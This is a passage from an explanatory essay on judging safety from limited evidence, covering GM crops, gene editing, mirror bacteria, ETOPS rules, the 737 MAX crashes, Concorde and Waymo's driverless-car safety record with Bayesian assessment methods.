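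A regulator can also set a burden of proof that is impossible to meet by prohibiting all releases until experience has shown them to be safe. The ban prevents that experience, so the proof would have to come from contained experiments and an understanding of the mechanism, as it did for K-12.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule. Decision-makers should concentrate on avoiding the worst outcome when they have no reliable probabilities, when being cautious means giving up little they care about, and when the worst outcome is realistic and unacceptable. This answers much of Sunstein's objection, since few activities meet all the conditions. GM crops may not meet them, because regulators had relevant evidence from plant breeding, field trials and other countries' harvests, and people disagreed strongly about how much farmers and consumers would lose by waiting.

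### Later evidence on GM crops, and the rules on gene editing

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed more than 900 publications on GM crops. It found no substantiated evidence that foods from the crops then on sale were riskier to health than conventional foods. It also compared rates of cancer, obesity and other conditions in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with rates in western Europe, where people had eaten little of it. The long-term patterns showed no sign of harm from GM food. Such comparisons can miss a small effect, but a large and common one would probably have shown up.

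The committee found no conclusive evidence that the crops had damaged the environment, though it noted that such effects are hard to establish. The clearest problem was agricultural and, as in the British trials, came from how people used the crops. Farmers had relied so heavily on one weedkiller, glyphosate, that many weeds evolved resistance to it.

This record comes mostly from herbicide-tolerant and insect-resistant plants. It is weaker evidence about a plant with a very different trait, such as producing a drug, because the mechanism and the worst case would differ. The record also includes a containment failure. In 2000, StarLink, a Bt maize that American regulators had approved only for animal feed, was found in taco shells. US health officials tested people who reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that the maize protein was responsible.

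In 2015, EU politicians allowed member states to restrict the cultivation of genetically engineered crops for reasons such as land use or farm policy, whatever the crops' safety record. Seventeen countries soon did so across all or most of their territory.

Gene editing has reopened the question of which safety record is relevant. It can make small changes at chosen places in a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited organisms fall under the GM rules, while plants from older methods that cause random mutations with radiation or chemicals remain exempt. Berg and Singer complained of a similar inconsistency in 1995, when rules were stricter for plants with precise, known changes than for conventionally bred plants with unknown ones.

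In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new law. Plants with no more than 20 genetic changes of specified kinds would count as equivalent to conventional plants and be exempt from most of the GM rules, unless the changes made them tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide. Other gene-edited plants would still need a risk assessment and authorization. The main provisions take effect only two years after the law enters into force, so in 2026 gene-edited crops still needed approval under the older system.

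The exemption assumes that the long safety record of conventional breeding also applies to edited plants that breeding could have produced. The European Food Safety Authority supports part of this reasoning, as it found no new hazards specific to simple edits compared with conventional breeding. France's food safety agency has argued that the threshold of 20 edits lacks a sound scientific basis. The number of edits is a poor measure of risk, since one change can make a plant toxic and twenty can have no effect. The stronger reason for treating edited and conventionally bred plants alike is that conventional breeding can produce the same plant.

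### Mirror bacteria

Scientists are debating whether to restrict mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms use the same forms for their proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to build mirror cells, warned in *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to control such a bacterium. They said it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that its spread could be irreversible.

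The group recommended against creating mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It said funders should refuse to support work with that goal, but that research on mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as medicines, should continue. The group thought making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

With no trials, the rule of three cannot put the upper limit on the failure rate below 100%. Staged deployment would not help much either, because an organism that reproduces can turn a small release into a large one. The case for restraint therefore depends entirely on biological reasoning about the mechanism, as it did in the 1974 letter. That letter overestimated the danger, which is a reason to examine the new argument closely. But its concern was what foreign DNA might do to a familiar bacterium, which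 experts on that bacterium could soon address, whereas there is no mirror organism to study.

Refraining from making mirror bacteria also sacrifices less now than the 1974 moratorium did. The moratorium stopped experiments that laboratories were ready to carry out and that quickly proved valuable. Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, and most of the expected medical benefits come from mirror molecules alone. Gardiner's conditions fit this case much better than they fit GM crops, if the catastrophe is realistic. Some biologists doubt that it is, because they question whether mirror bacteria could thrive outside a laboratory.

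The harder dispute is over how early a restriction should begin. Ting Zhu, a biochemist who builds mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms remain a distant prospect and that fear of them should not stop useful molecular research. Banning only the final step would preserve that research but leave little time to act once the earlier steps were complete. A broader ban would give up more benefits, with weaker evidence to justify it. Researchers can study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules without making anything that can reproduce, but there is no agreement on which results would be reassuring enough to lift the restriction, or who would decide.

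## Twin-engine ocean flights and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators, unlike the biologists debating mirror bacteria, agreed on what evidence would justify easing a restriction on twin-engine airliners. For decades, American rules kept these aircraft within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport. From 1985, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let them fly farther from airports if their engines had run for long enough with few enough failures. Three decades later, the FAA relied on an older aircraft's record when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a new version of the 737. Two of the new aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

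### How engine records became flying time

*Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013) traces the 60-minute rule to 1953, when piston engines failed about once every 4,000 hours. Under the rule, an aircraft that lost one engine would have to fly on the other for no more than an hour. Jet engines proved far more reliable, and in 1977 the FAA allowed 75 minutes on some Caribbean routes, where airports were plentiful and the weather was mild.

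When Boeing asked to send twin-engine airliners across the Atlantic, FAA Administrator Lynn Helms replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he agreed. He mainly worried about whether a single engine could power the controls, electronics and de-icing equipment while also keeping the aircraft in the air. In response, Boeing added a fourth electrical generator to its 767 and improved fire suppression in the cargo hold.

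The FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985) set conditions for twin-engine planes to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport. Airlines call this system of permissions ETOPS. The central measure in ETOPS is the in-flight shutdown rate, the number of engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours across all aircraft of one type with the same engine. The threshold for 120 minutes was 0.05. In December 1988 the FAA began to allow 180 minutes, with a threshold of 0.02. The FAA's current certification rules, in *Appendix K*, still contain both numbers.

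The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes a staged deployment, with the evidence for each step specified in advance. An aircraft type normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service before the FAA would assess it. Engineers then examined the cause of each engine shutdown and listed the repairs that would prevent another. An airline needed a year's experience with the aircraft before it could fly 120-minute routes, and another year on those routes before it could fly 180-minute ones.

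At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, there would be an average of five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours. If the true rate were 0.05, the chance of five or fewer would be only about 1.5%. The required record was therefore long enough to distinguish the two thresholds fairly well.

McDonnell Douglas objected that economic gain could never balance the consequences of relaxing the rule too early. The company had a commercial reason to object, since it sold no long-range twin-engine airliner at the time, but the main weakness of its argument is that it gives no way to tell when it would no longer be too early.

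### The chance of losing both engines

Suppose that each engine shuts down r times per hour and that failures are independent. On a flight of T hours, the chance that one of the two engines stops is about 2rT. The crew then needs at most D hours to reach an airport, and the chance that the second engine stops in that time is rD. The probability of losing both is

2rT × rD = 2r²TD

A rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours makes r equal to 0.00002. For an eight-hour flight that is always three hours from an airport, the result is

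2 × 0.00002² × 8 × 3 = 0.000000019

or about one in 52 million flights. Real flights spend much of their time closer to an airport, so the true figure would be lower. Dividing by T gives the risk per flight hour.

| Case | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Independent loss of both engines |
|---|---|---|
| Piston engines of 1952, 60 minutes | 0.25 | 1 in 8 million flight hours |
| 120-minute threshold | 0.05 | 1 in 100 million |
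| 180-minute threshold | 0.02 | 1 in 420 million |
| Rate achieved later, 180 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 1.7 billion |

The first result matches the historical estimate that DeSantis cites for piston engines. The second equals the limit in the 1985 circular, which allowed at most one loss of both engines from independent causes per 100 million hours. The risk rises in proportion to the time to an airport but with the square of the shutdown rate, so a jet three hours from land could be much safer than a piston aircraft one hour away.

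Nobody could have tested these figures directly. The 250,000 engine-hours that the FAA wanted amount to 125,000 flight hours, about 1/800 of the flight time in which one double failure would be expected at the permitted rate. The FAA instead calculated the rate of double failures from the rate of single failures. The result depends on the assumption that the engines fail independently, and the nuclear fault trees relied on a similar assumption.

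### Causes that stop both engines

Two Boeing 767s lost power in both engines in the summer of 1983. In July an Air Canada crew ran out of fuel because ground staff had converted units incorrectly and loaded only half of what the flight needed. The captain, an experienced glider pilot, landed at a former air base. A month later a United Airlines crew shut down both engines when they overheated, and restarted them after losing about 4,900 feet of altitude. In August 2001 a fuel leak left an Airbus A330 without power over the Atlantic, and its crew glided to the Azores.

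Dick Taylor of Boeing pointed out that running out of fuel stops every engine. Extra engines protect only against failures with separate causes. The same reasoning limits the ETOPS calculation, because a low rate of single-engine shutdowns is only weak evidence that events stopping both engines at once are rare.

Maintenance mistakes can cause such an event. In May 1983 mechanics left the same oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet bound for Nassau. All three lost oil, and the crew reached Miami only by restarting the engine they had shut down first. Early in the ETOPS programme, maintenance problems led to three engine shutdowns for lack of oil, one because mechanics had not tightened a gearbox part. ETOPS rules now restrict airlines from doing the same work on both engines during one visit, so that one person's mistake is less likely to disable both.

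As with a reactor's cooling pumps, common causes can account for most of the risk even if they are behind only a small share of failures. If one shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, the chance of losing both on the eight-hour flight would be about one in three million, roughly 17 times what it would be if the engines failed independently.

Some dangers on a long diversion are unrelated to the engines. The FAA puts the rate of cargo and baggage fires at about one per 10 million flight hours, roughly 40 times the rate of independent double engine failure at the 180-minute threshold. Aviation Today's *Safety ETOPS Revisited* (2003) suggested that electrical fires might also threaten long flights more than engine failures do.

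In a 1987 report commissioned by the FAA, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology criticised the rules. The rules based diversion times on still air, but a strong headwind could lengthen a diversion by 20% or more, and fire suppression might last only a few minutes beyond the official limit. The FAA also did not require airlines to practise long single-engine flights, so the first full trial of a diversion might take place with passengers on board. The agency at first resisted a request from the pilots' union to release the report.

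Regulators can also misread the shutdown rate for a small airline. Ten twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown raises the fleet's rate to 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours. That is above a limit of 0.01, and the rate stays there until the shutdown drops out of the 12-month average. The FAA does not withdraw permission just because an airline exceeds the limit. It asks the airline to investigate, and may shorten the permitted diversion time if several shutdowns have a common cause.

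The monitoring probably made engines safer. Engineers once thought 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours was the best rate the industry could achieve, but by 2007 rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower. The FAA attributes the drop to design changes and better maintenance. Defense Daily calculated that at a rate of 0.01, a twin-engine airliner on eight-hour flights would have one shutdown about every 6,200 flights.

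### The 777 and approval without service experience

Boeing wanted its 777, launched in 1990, to fly 180-minute routes from its first day in service. The usual rules would have kept it off most ocean routes until the fleet had logged enough engine-hours, and an airline would have needed two years' experience before flying 180-minute routes. Rival aircraft with three or four engines could cross the Pacific on delivery.

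The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) replaced the service record with five requirements:

- the design had to prevent engine shutdowns, where earlier rules had asked only that an aircraft survive them;
- Boeing had to eliminate problems that had caused shutdowns or diversions on earlier aircraft;
- tests had to prove that those solutions worked, and had to include 3,000 simulated flights for an engine and 1,000 real flights for a complete aircraft;
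- failures during testing had to be similar in number and kind to those of aircraft that already had 180-minute approval;
- Boeing had to correct every problem relevant to ETOPS before approval, and promptly report any that came later.

In The Seattle Times' *Boeing's 777 Will Be Tops When It Comes To Etops* (1993), a defence of the plan, Boeing promised more than 70 new tests for the engines and 140 for other systems. Boeing also flew eight three-hour diversions on one engine, as much diversion time as the 767 accumulated in its first five years of ETOPS service. The journalist Guy Norris reported that United Airlines flew 90 of the 1,000 test flights to rehearse normal service.

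The FAA set the test at 3,000 engine cycles because 99% of the problems that had caused shutdowns on earlier ETOPS aircraft had appeared within that many cycles. This was a good reason to expect the test to reveal faults that affect every engine, but a weaker reason to expect it to reveal a fault that affects one engine in a hundred or occurs only in unusual weather.

The tests provided little statistical evidence. By 1995 the 777 had flown about 3,000 hours, or 6,000 engine-hours. Even with no engine shutdowns, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.5 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, 25 times the 180-minute threshold. The FAA conceded that the tests were not a statistically significant sample and declined to set a numerical target for them. It argued instead that most early failures came from basic flaws in design or manufacturing, which thorough testing could find, and that aircraft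 with few such problems in testing had generally had few in service.

Its main example was the Airbus A320. Four months after it entered service, the aircraft's shutdown rate was 0.14, seven times the 180-minute threshold, and it took 16 months to fall to 0.02. But the fleet had only two shutdowns in its first two years. One shutdown in about 7,000 engine-hours produces a rate of 0.14, so the FAA concluded that the A320 had been reliable from the start. This is plausible, but the numbers were so small that a worse engine could also have had few shutdowns in its first year.

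Several groups objected. Richard Livingston of the Airline Passengers Association of North America said that no amount of testing could replace daily use. Bob Reich, a United pilot who followed the issue for the pilots' union, called the plan a marketing ploy, though he later wrote that the extra scrutiny would make the 777 a far better aircraft. Airbus, whose four-engine A340 competed with the 777, feared that one or two dramatic incidents would turn the public against all twin-engine ocean flights. But by June 1995 the International Airline Passengers Association was satisfied, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing Gets Critical Boost For Its Two-Engine 777 Jet* (1995).

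European regulators chose a middle course, allowing 120 minutes at first and 180 only after 20,000 hours of service for engines derived from older models, or 50,000 for the new General Electric engine. Air & Space Magazine's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful* describes this as a one-year limit for European airlines. The FAA granted 180 minutes in May 1995 to the version with Pratt & Whitney engines, and United started service on 7 June. United voluntarily stayed within 120 minutes for the first few months to reassure its pilots. The General Electric version needed its own 1,000-flight test. FlightGlobal reported that this test had started only at the end of March 1996, after long delays.

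According to Boeing (2007), the 777 had made a million ETOPS flights by May 2007. In March 2003, a United crew shut down an overheating engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other before landing safely in Hawaii. DeSantis found that, up to 2013, no ETOPS flight had been lost to a danger the rules were meant to prevent. A million flights without such a loss limit its rate to about one in 333,000, which is far too high a limit to confirm the calculated rate of one in 52 million. The low rate of single shutdowns remains the better evidence about independent failures.

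In January 2008 a British Airways 777 arriving from Beijing lost most of the thrust from both engines and landed short of the runway at Heathrow, killing no one. Ice had collected in the fuel system during the long, cold flight and blocked the same component on each side. DeSantis does not count this as an ETOPS accident because it happened during landing, which is fair for an accident count. But the event shows that a common-cause failure could go undiscovered through all the special tests and more than twelve years of service.

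This does not mean the FAA should have refused approval in 1995, since a year of 120-minute flights would probably not have revealed the ice problem either. Europe's limit imposed little burden and guarded against more ordinary faults. Regulators have since approved much longer limits. AeroXplorer's *How ETOPS Changed Long-Haul Flying Forever* gives 330 minutes for the 777 and 370 for the Airbus A350.

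### A record borrowed from older 737s

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending a certificate from 1967. Under the agency's rule for changed products, a manufacturer has to meet current standards mainly for the parts that a change affects. This is reasonable if the rest of the aircraft has a long, good record. The previous generation, the 737 NG, had been in service for about 20 years, with roughly one fatal crash per 10 million flights.

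The MAX had larger engines, which Boeing mounted farther forward and higher on the wing. When the nose was very high, the engines produced extra lift, which made the control column lighter to pull than the rules allowed. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

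The first version of MCAS acted only in sharp, high-speed manoeuvres, and only when two kinds of measurement agreed. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds. A single sensor measuring the wing's angle to the airflow could now activate it, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. If the sensor kept giving a false reading, MCAS would act again a few seconds after the pilots had countered it. On the NG, pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down, but MCAS bypassed that safeguard.

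Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise a malfunction and switch off the stabiliser's motor. It did not describe MCAS in their manual, and the FAA let NG pilots move to the MAX after a short computer course, with no simulator session. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training officials about the extension of MCAS to low speeds.

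The NG's record was still good evidence about the MAX's fuselage, landing gear and many other parts. But no number of NG flights could provide information about MCAS, which introduced a new way to lose control of the aircraft and removed a safeguard. Driverless cars raise the same problem every time their software changes.

### The risk estimate after the first crash

On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor that was wrong by about 21 degrees had repeatedly activated MCAS. The same aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way on its previous flight. That crew switched off the stabiliser motor, reportedly with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and flew on to Jakarta. The crew's report did not fully describe this near miss, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

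On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to handle unwanted stabiliser movement, and Boeing began to rewrite the MCAS software. In December the FAA estimated that MCAS, if left uncorrected, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared the fix. Congressional investigators made the estimate public a year later.

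Fifteen crashes is an alarming total but a low rate per flight. If each aircraft made 1,500 flights a year for 30 years, the fleet would make 216 million flights, with one such crash in about every 14 million. Adding these crashes to the NG's fatal-crash rate of one in 10 million flights would roughly double it. Since the correction was only months away, the expected harm from waiting looked small.

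The estimate already fit the record poorly. The Lion Air crash had happened within roughly the first 300,000 MAX flights, and if the risk were one crash in 14 million flights, the chance of a crash that early was about 2%. The risk depended heavily on how often crews would respond correctly to a confusing set of alarms. Of the two crews known to have faced the fault, one had crashed and the other had landed safely with an extra pilot in the cockpit. Two cases were too few to establish how often crews would fail, but they were a reason to doubt that nearly all would cope.

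### The second crash and the grounding

On Sunday 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. China and Indonesia grounded their MAX fleets on Monday. China pointed out that both aircraft had been nearly new and had crashed soon after take-off. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union's regulator followed on Tuesday. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review had found no systemic performance problems and "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

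The FAA grounded the MAX on Wednesday, a few hours after Canada did. Improved satellite tracking data showed that the Ethiopian aircraft had climbed and dived much as the Lion Air one had. Investigators at the crash site had also found the screw that moves the stabiliser, in a position that would have pushed the nose down.

Published estimates of how many flights the MAX had made by then vary, but half a million is a reasonable round number. Two fatal crashes in that many flights is a rate of one in 250,000. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number of crashes runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so the true rate could have been as low as one in 2.1 million flights or as high as one in 69,000. Even the lowest rate in that range is almost five times the NG's.

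If the MAX had been as safe as the NG, the chance of two or more fatal crashes in half a million flights would have been about one in 800. That is weaker evidence than it appears, because airlines fly dozens of aircraft models and any of them could have had two crashes by bad luck. The similarity of the two flights was stronger evidence than the number of crashes, because the tracking data indicated that the same failure, rather than two separate ones, had probably caused both.

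The FAA reasonably asked for evidence of a link, since crashes soon after take-off can have many causes. But it already knew of a flaw that could bring down another MAX, and airlines were still waiting for the new software. It should have taken that into account when assessing the second crash, rather than treating the crash as unexplained until the data arrived.

A brief grounding was also a small burden compared with the risk. Nearly 400 aircraft making four flights a day would have flown about 3,200 times in the two days between the Chinese and American decisions. At a rate of one crash per 250,000 flights, the chance of a third crash in that time was a little over 1%, which amounts to about two expected deaths. Useful data was likely to arrive within days, and regulators could have let the aircraft fly again if it had shown no link between the first two crashes.

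The American grounding lasted 20 months. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the column. Pilots must also train in a simulator. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 over Oregon in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day, although nobody had died and the cause was still under investigation.

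### Concorde

The supersonic Concorde carried passengers from 1976 without a fatal accident until 25 July 2000, when an Air France flight crashed near Paris, killing 113 people. Only 14 Concordes ever entered airline service, and they had made roughly 90,000 flights by then. The crash raised Concorde's fatal-accident rate from zero to about 11 per million flights, more than 100 times the NG's.

The crash changed the range of plausible accident rates much less. Before it, the rule of three gave an upper limit of one fatal accident in 30,000 flights. Afterward, the limit rose to about one in 19,000. Concorde had flown too little for its clean record to show that it was as safe as an ordinary airliner.

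Concorde's near misses were more informative. In the crash, a tyre burst after running over a strip of metal on the runway, and the debris led to a ruptured fuel tank and a fire. French investigators counted 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres. Six of these had punctured a fuel tank, a rate of about one in every 15,000 flights. In August 2000, regulators withdrew Concorde's permission to fly. It returned to service in November 2001 with stronger tyres and Kevlar linings in its tanks.

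## Driverless cars and records that change with each update

Concorde changed little between entering service in 1976 and the crash in 2000. Driverless car companies, however, update their software many times a year, so a car may have driven most of its past miles on software it no longer uses.

Driverless cars are narrow AI systems, built for one task, and they have the best-measured safety record of any AI system that can physically hurt people. Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026.

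### How many miles would be enough

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe. If each mile is an independent trial with the same probability p of a death, the rule of three gives the answer:

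n ≈ 3/p = 3/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Strigini (2021) estimates that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The calculation assumes that nobody dies, although a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles. If people do die, the required mileage is much larger. Zhao and colleagues cite RAND's estimate that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would need to drive almost five billion miles, during which about 43 people would die.

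Waymo says its fleet drives 4 million or more miles a week. At that rate, its cars probably passed 275 million miles in early July 2026. That did not settle the question, because people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so at most three were fatal, unless police reports for others are still missing.

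With one fatal crash in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit on the rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles. With three fatal crashes, it is 2.9. Both limits are above the human rate of 1.09. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo because the national rate spreads a fatal crash between two human drivers over the miles of both cars, while a crash between a Waymo and another car counts in full against Waymo's miles. But Waymo also concludes that it has driven too few miles to judge its death rate.

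### Waymo's crashes compared with those of human drivers

Injuries are common enough that Waymo's record on them can be judged. The table compares Waymo's crashes through June 2026, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Crashes with a reported injury | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
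| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All types | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Human drivers would also have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with Waymo's three. Because three is a small number, the true reduction could be from 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, the range is 79% to 85%. These ranges treat the human rate as exact, which makes little difference because human drivers cover billions of miles in the same cities.

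The choice of human benchmark matters more. Waymo's researchers use police reports and mileage from the same counties, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the districts where the company's cars drive most. They also raise the human rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74% instead of 82%.

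The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles of Waymo driving with those for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Newer vehicles therefore explain little of the difference. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to beat, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

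The newest peer-reviewed comparison of this kind, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* lists its main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. Waymo researchers led the study and used the same methods for the later miles. The company has an interest in the result, but it must report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. It also publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

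### Roads, weather and faults outside the record

Waymo has driven few miles on freeways and leaves them out of its comparison. Of the injury crashes that its cars avoided, 63% were at intersections or with pedestrians and cyclists, which are rare on freeways. Rear-end crashes, where the improvement was smallest, are common there. Higher speeds also make crashes more severe. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, take 15 metres per second, about 34 miles per hour, as the speed above which a collision between cars is likely to cause severe injuries. The city record is good evidence that the cars can detect and avoid other vehicles, but an 82% reduction on city streets does not justify expecting the same on freeways.

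The record contains almost no evidence about snow, because none of the five cities in the comparison gets much of it. Snow affects how well a car's sensors detect the road and how well the car can stop.

Waymo's safety record has carried over fairly well between cities so far. Its cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in all five cities, with reductions from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. The record in a single city is often too short to be convincing on its own. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars drove 8.6 million miles without a serious injury, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten, so the absence of such crashes among Waymo's cars there is much stronger evidence.

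Some dangerous faults have had little effect on the injury figures. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart, because the software misjudged how the truck would move while another vehicle was towing it at an angle. All the cars shared that software, so this was a common-cause failure. In 2025, school officials in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, some after the company had changed the software to prevent it. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 to correct the fault. No child was hurt, so the crash rate did not reveal the flaw, although a single accident of this kind could kill a child.

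### Conservative Bayesian inference

RAND's calculation leaves out everything that engineers knew about a car before it went on the road. Conservative Bayesian inference can include that knowledge without requiring assessors to specify a complete prior, which few could defend. Assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, and the calculation uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

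Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a driverless shuttle has an accident on fewer than one trip in 1,000. Design reviews and simulations have made an assessor 80% sure that the rate is no more than one in 100,000. The assessor has no view about how the other 20% of the probability is spread over higher rates.

The worst prior puts the 80% at exactly one in 100,000, the highest rate that the stated belief allows. It puts the 20% just above one in 1,000, because an unacceptable shuttle with that rate is the hardest to distinguish from a good one. The odds that the shuttle is acceptable start at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. For 95% confidence they must reach 19 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply them by 4.75. Each trip without an accident multiplies them by about 1.00099, which gives

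n = ln 4.75 / 0.00099 ≈ 1,570 trips

The rule of three would require 3,000 trips. If the assessor had started only 20% sure, the odds would have to rise by a factor of 76, which would take about 4,370 trips.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to RAND's question. They imagine a company that aims for a death rate one hundredth of the human rate. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the company has met this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out only 10% sure needs 476 million. Justifying the 90% is hard because engineers cannot verify machine-learning software as thoroughly as conventional code. They suggest that confidence could come from a simpler backup system, such as one that only brings the car to a safe stop.

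A single death raises the required mileage from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles, by Zhao and colleagues' formula. They allow for the possibility that a successful design is almost perfect, with as little as one death per quadrillion miles. After a death, the worst prior assumes that all good designs are that safe, which makes the death the strongest possible evidence that the design is not a good one. The 1.6 billion figure is very pessimistic, and an assessor who could rule out near-perfection would need far fewer miles.

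In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out that the most cautious prior for a limit on the failure rate is not the most cautious for predicting a period without failures. An assessor who uses the same prior for both may be too optimistic.

### Using early trips to justify later ones

A small trial can be useful when the main worry is that the safety analysis is badly wrong. In an example from Strigini (2025), engineers calculate a rate of one accident in 10 million missions, but there is a 10% chance that the true rate is one in 100. The average rate is then about one in 1,000, almost entirely because of that 10% chance. After 500 missions without an accident, the average would fall to about seven in a million, because a system with a rate of one in 100 would probably have had one by then.

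Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turn this idea into a rule for expanding a fleet, which they call confidence bootstrapping. The assessor states the probability that the vehicle has no dangerous design fault and assumes the worst case for the remaining probability. An assessor who is initially 92% sure there is no such fault can, after a period without accidents, be 95% sure that there will be no accidents over five times as much further driving. If the company completes some of that driving without an accident, it can justify a larger amount.

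A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total driving grows with the square of time. The fleet then reaches six times its driving so far in √6, or about 2.45, times as long. One year without accidents therefore covers only about the next year and a half. In another of the paper's examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years. If the fleet stays that size, its record covers the next ten years. If the company instead adds ten vehicles a month, the record covers only ten months. Adding three a month for the first year keeps the covered period above 15 months.

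The rule works best for vehicles with a simple task in a controlled place, such as trucks in a mine, and for the first months of a road trial. It cannot replace a strong prior, because to be 95% sure of no accidents during 100 times as much driving as the vehicle has already done, the assessor must have been about 95% sure before it moved that it had no dangerous fault. A single accident also destroys that confidence. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover the stage when some accidents have happened but too few for ordinary statistics. Waymo is at this stage for deaths.

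### What a new version can inherit

The calculations so far assume that the vehicle stays the same. Zhao and colleagues also consider an updated version of a car that has already driven 69 million miles without a death, the distance their confident assessor required. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one, the old record counts in full and the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million. The same results apply to an unchanged car that moves to a new city.

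The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles that the first version needed, because the assessor had strong independent reasons to trust that version's design. For the new version, the assessor relies on a comparison with the old one, and there is a 20% chance that the comparison is wrong. A longer record for the old version would not remove that doubt, so on the same assumptions the new version would need at least 155 million miles however far the old one had driven. That is about nine months of driving at Waymo's pace, and the company would probably have changed the software again by then.

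Most of the evidence for an update must therefore come from tests that compare the two versions. Waymo tests every new release against set criteria before putting it on the road. In an earlier study, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the ways people cause deaths, but old human crashes cannot reveal new mistakes that only software would make.

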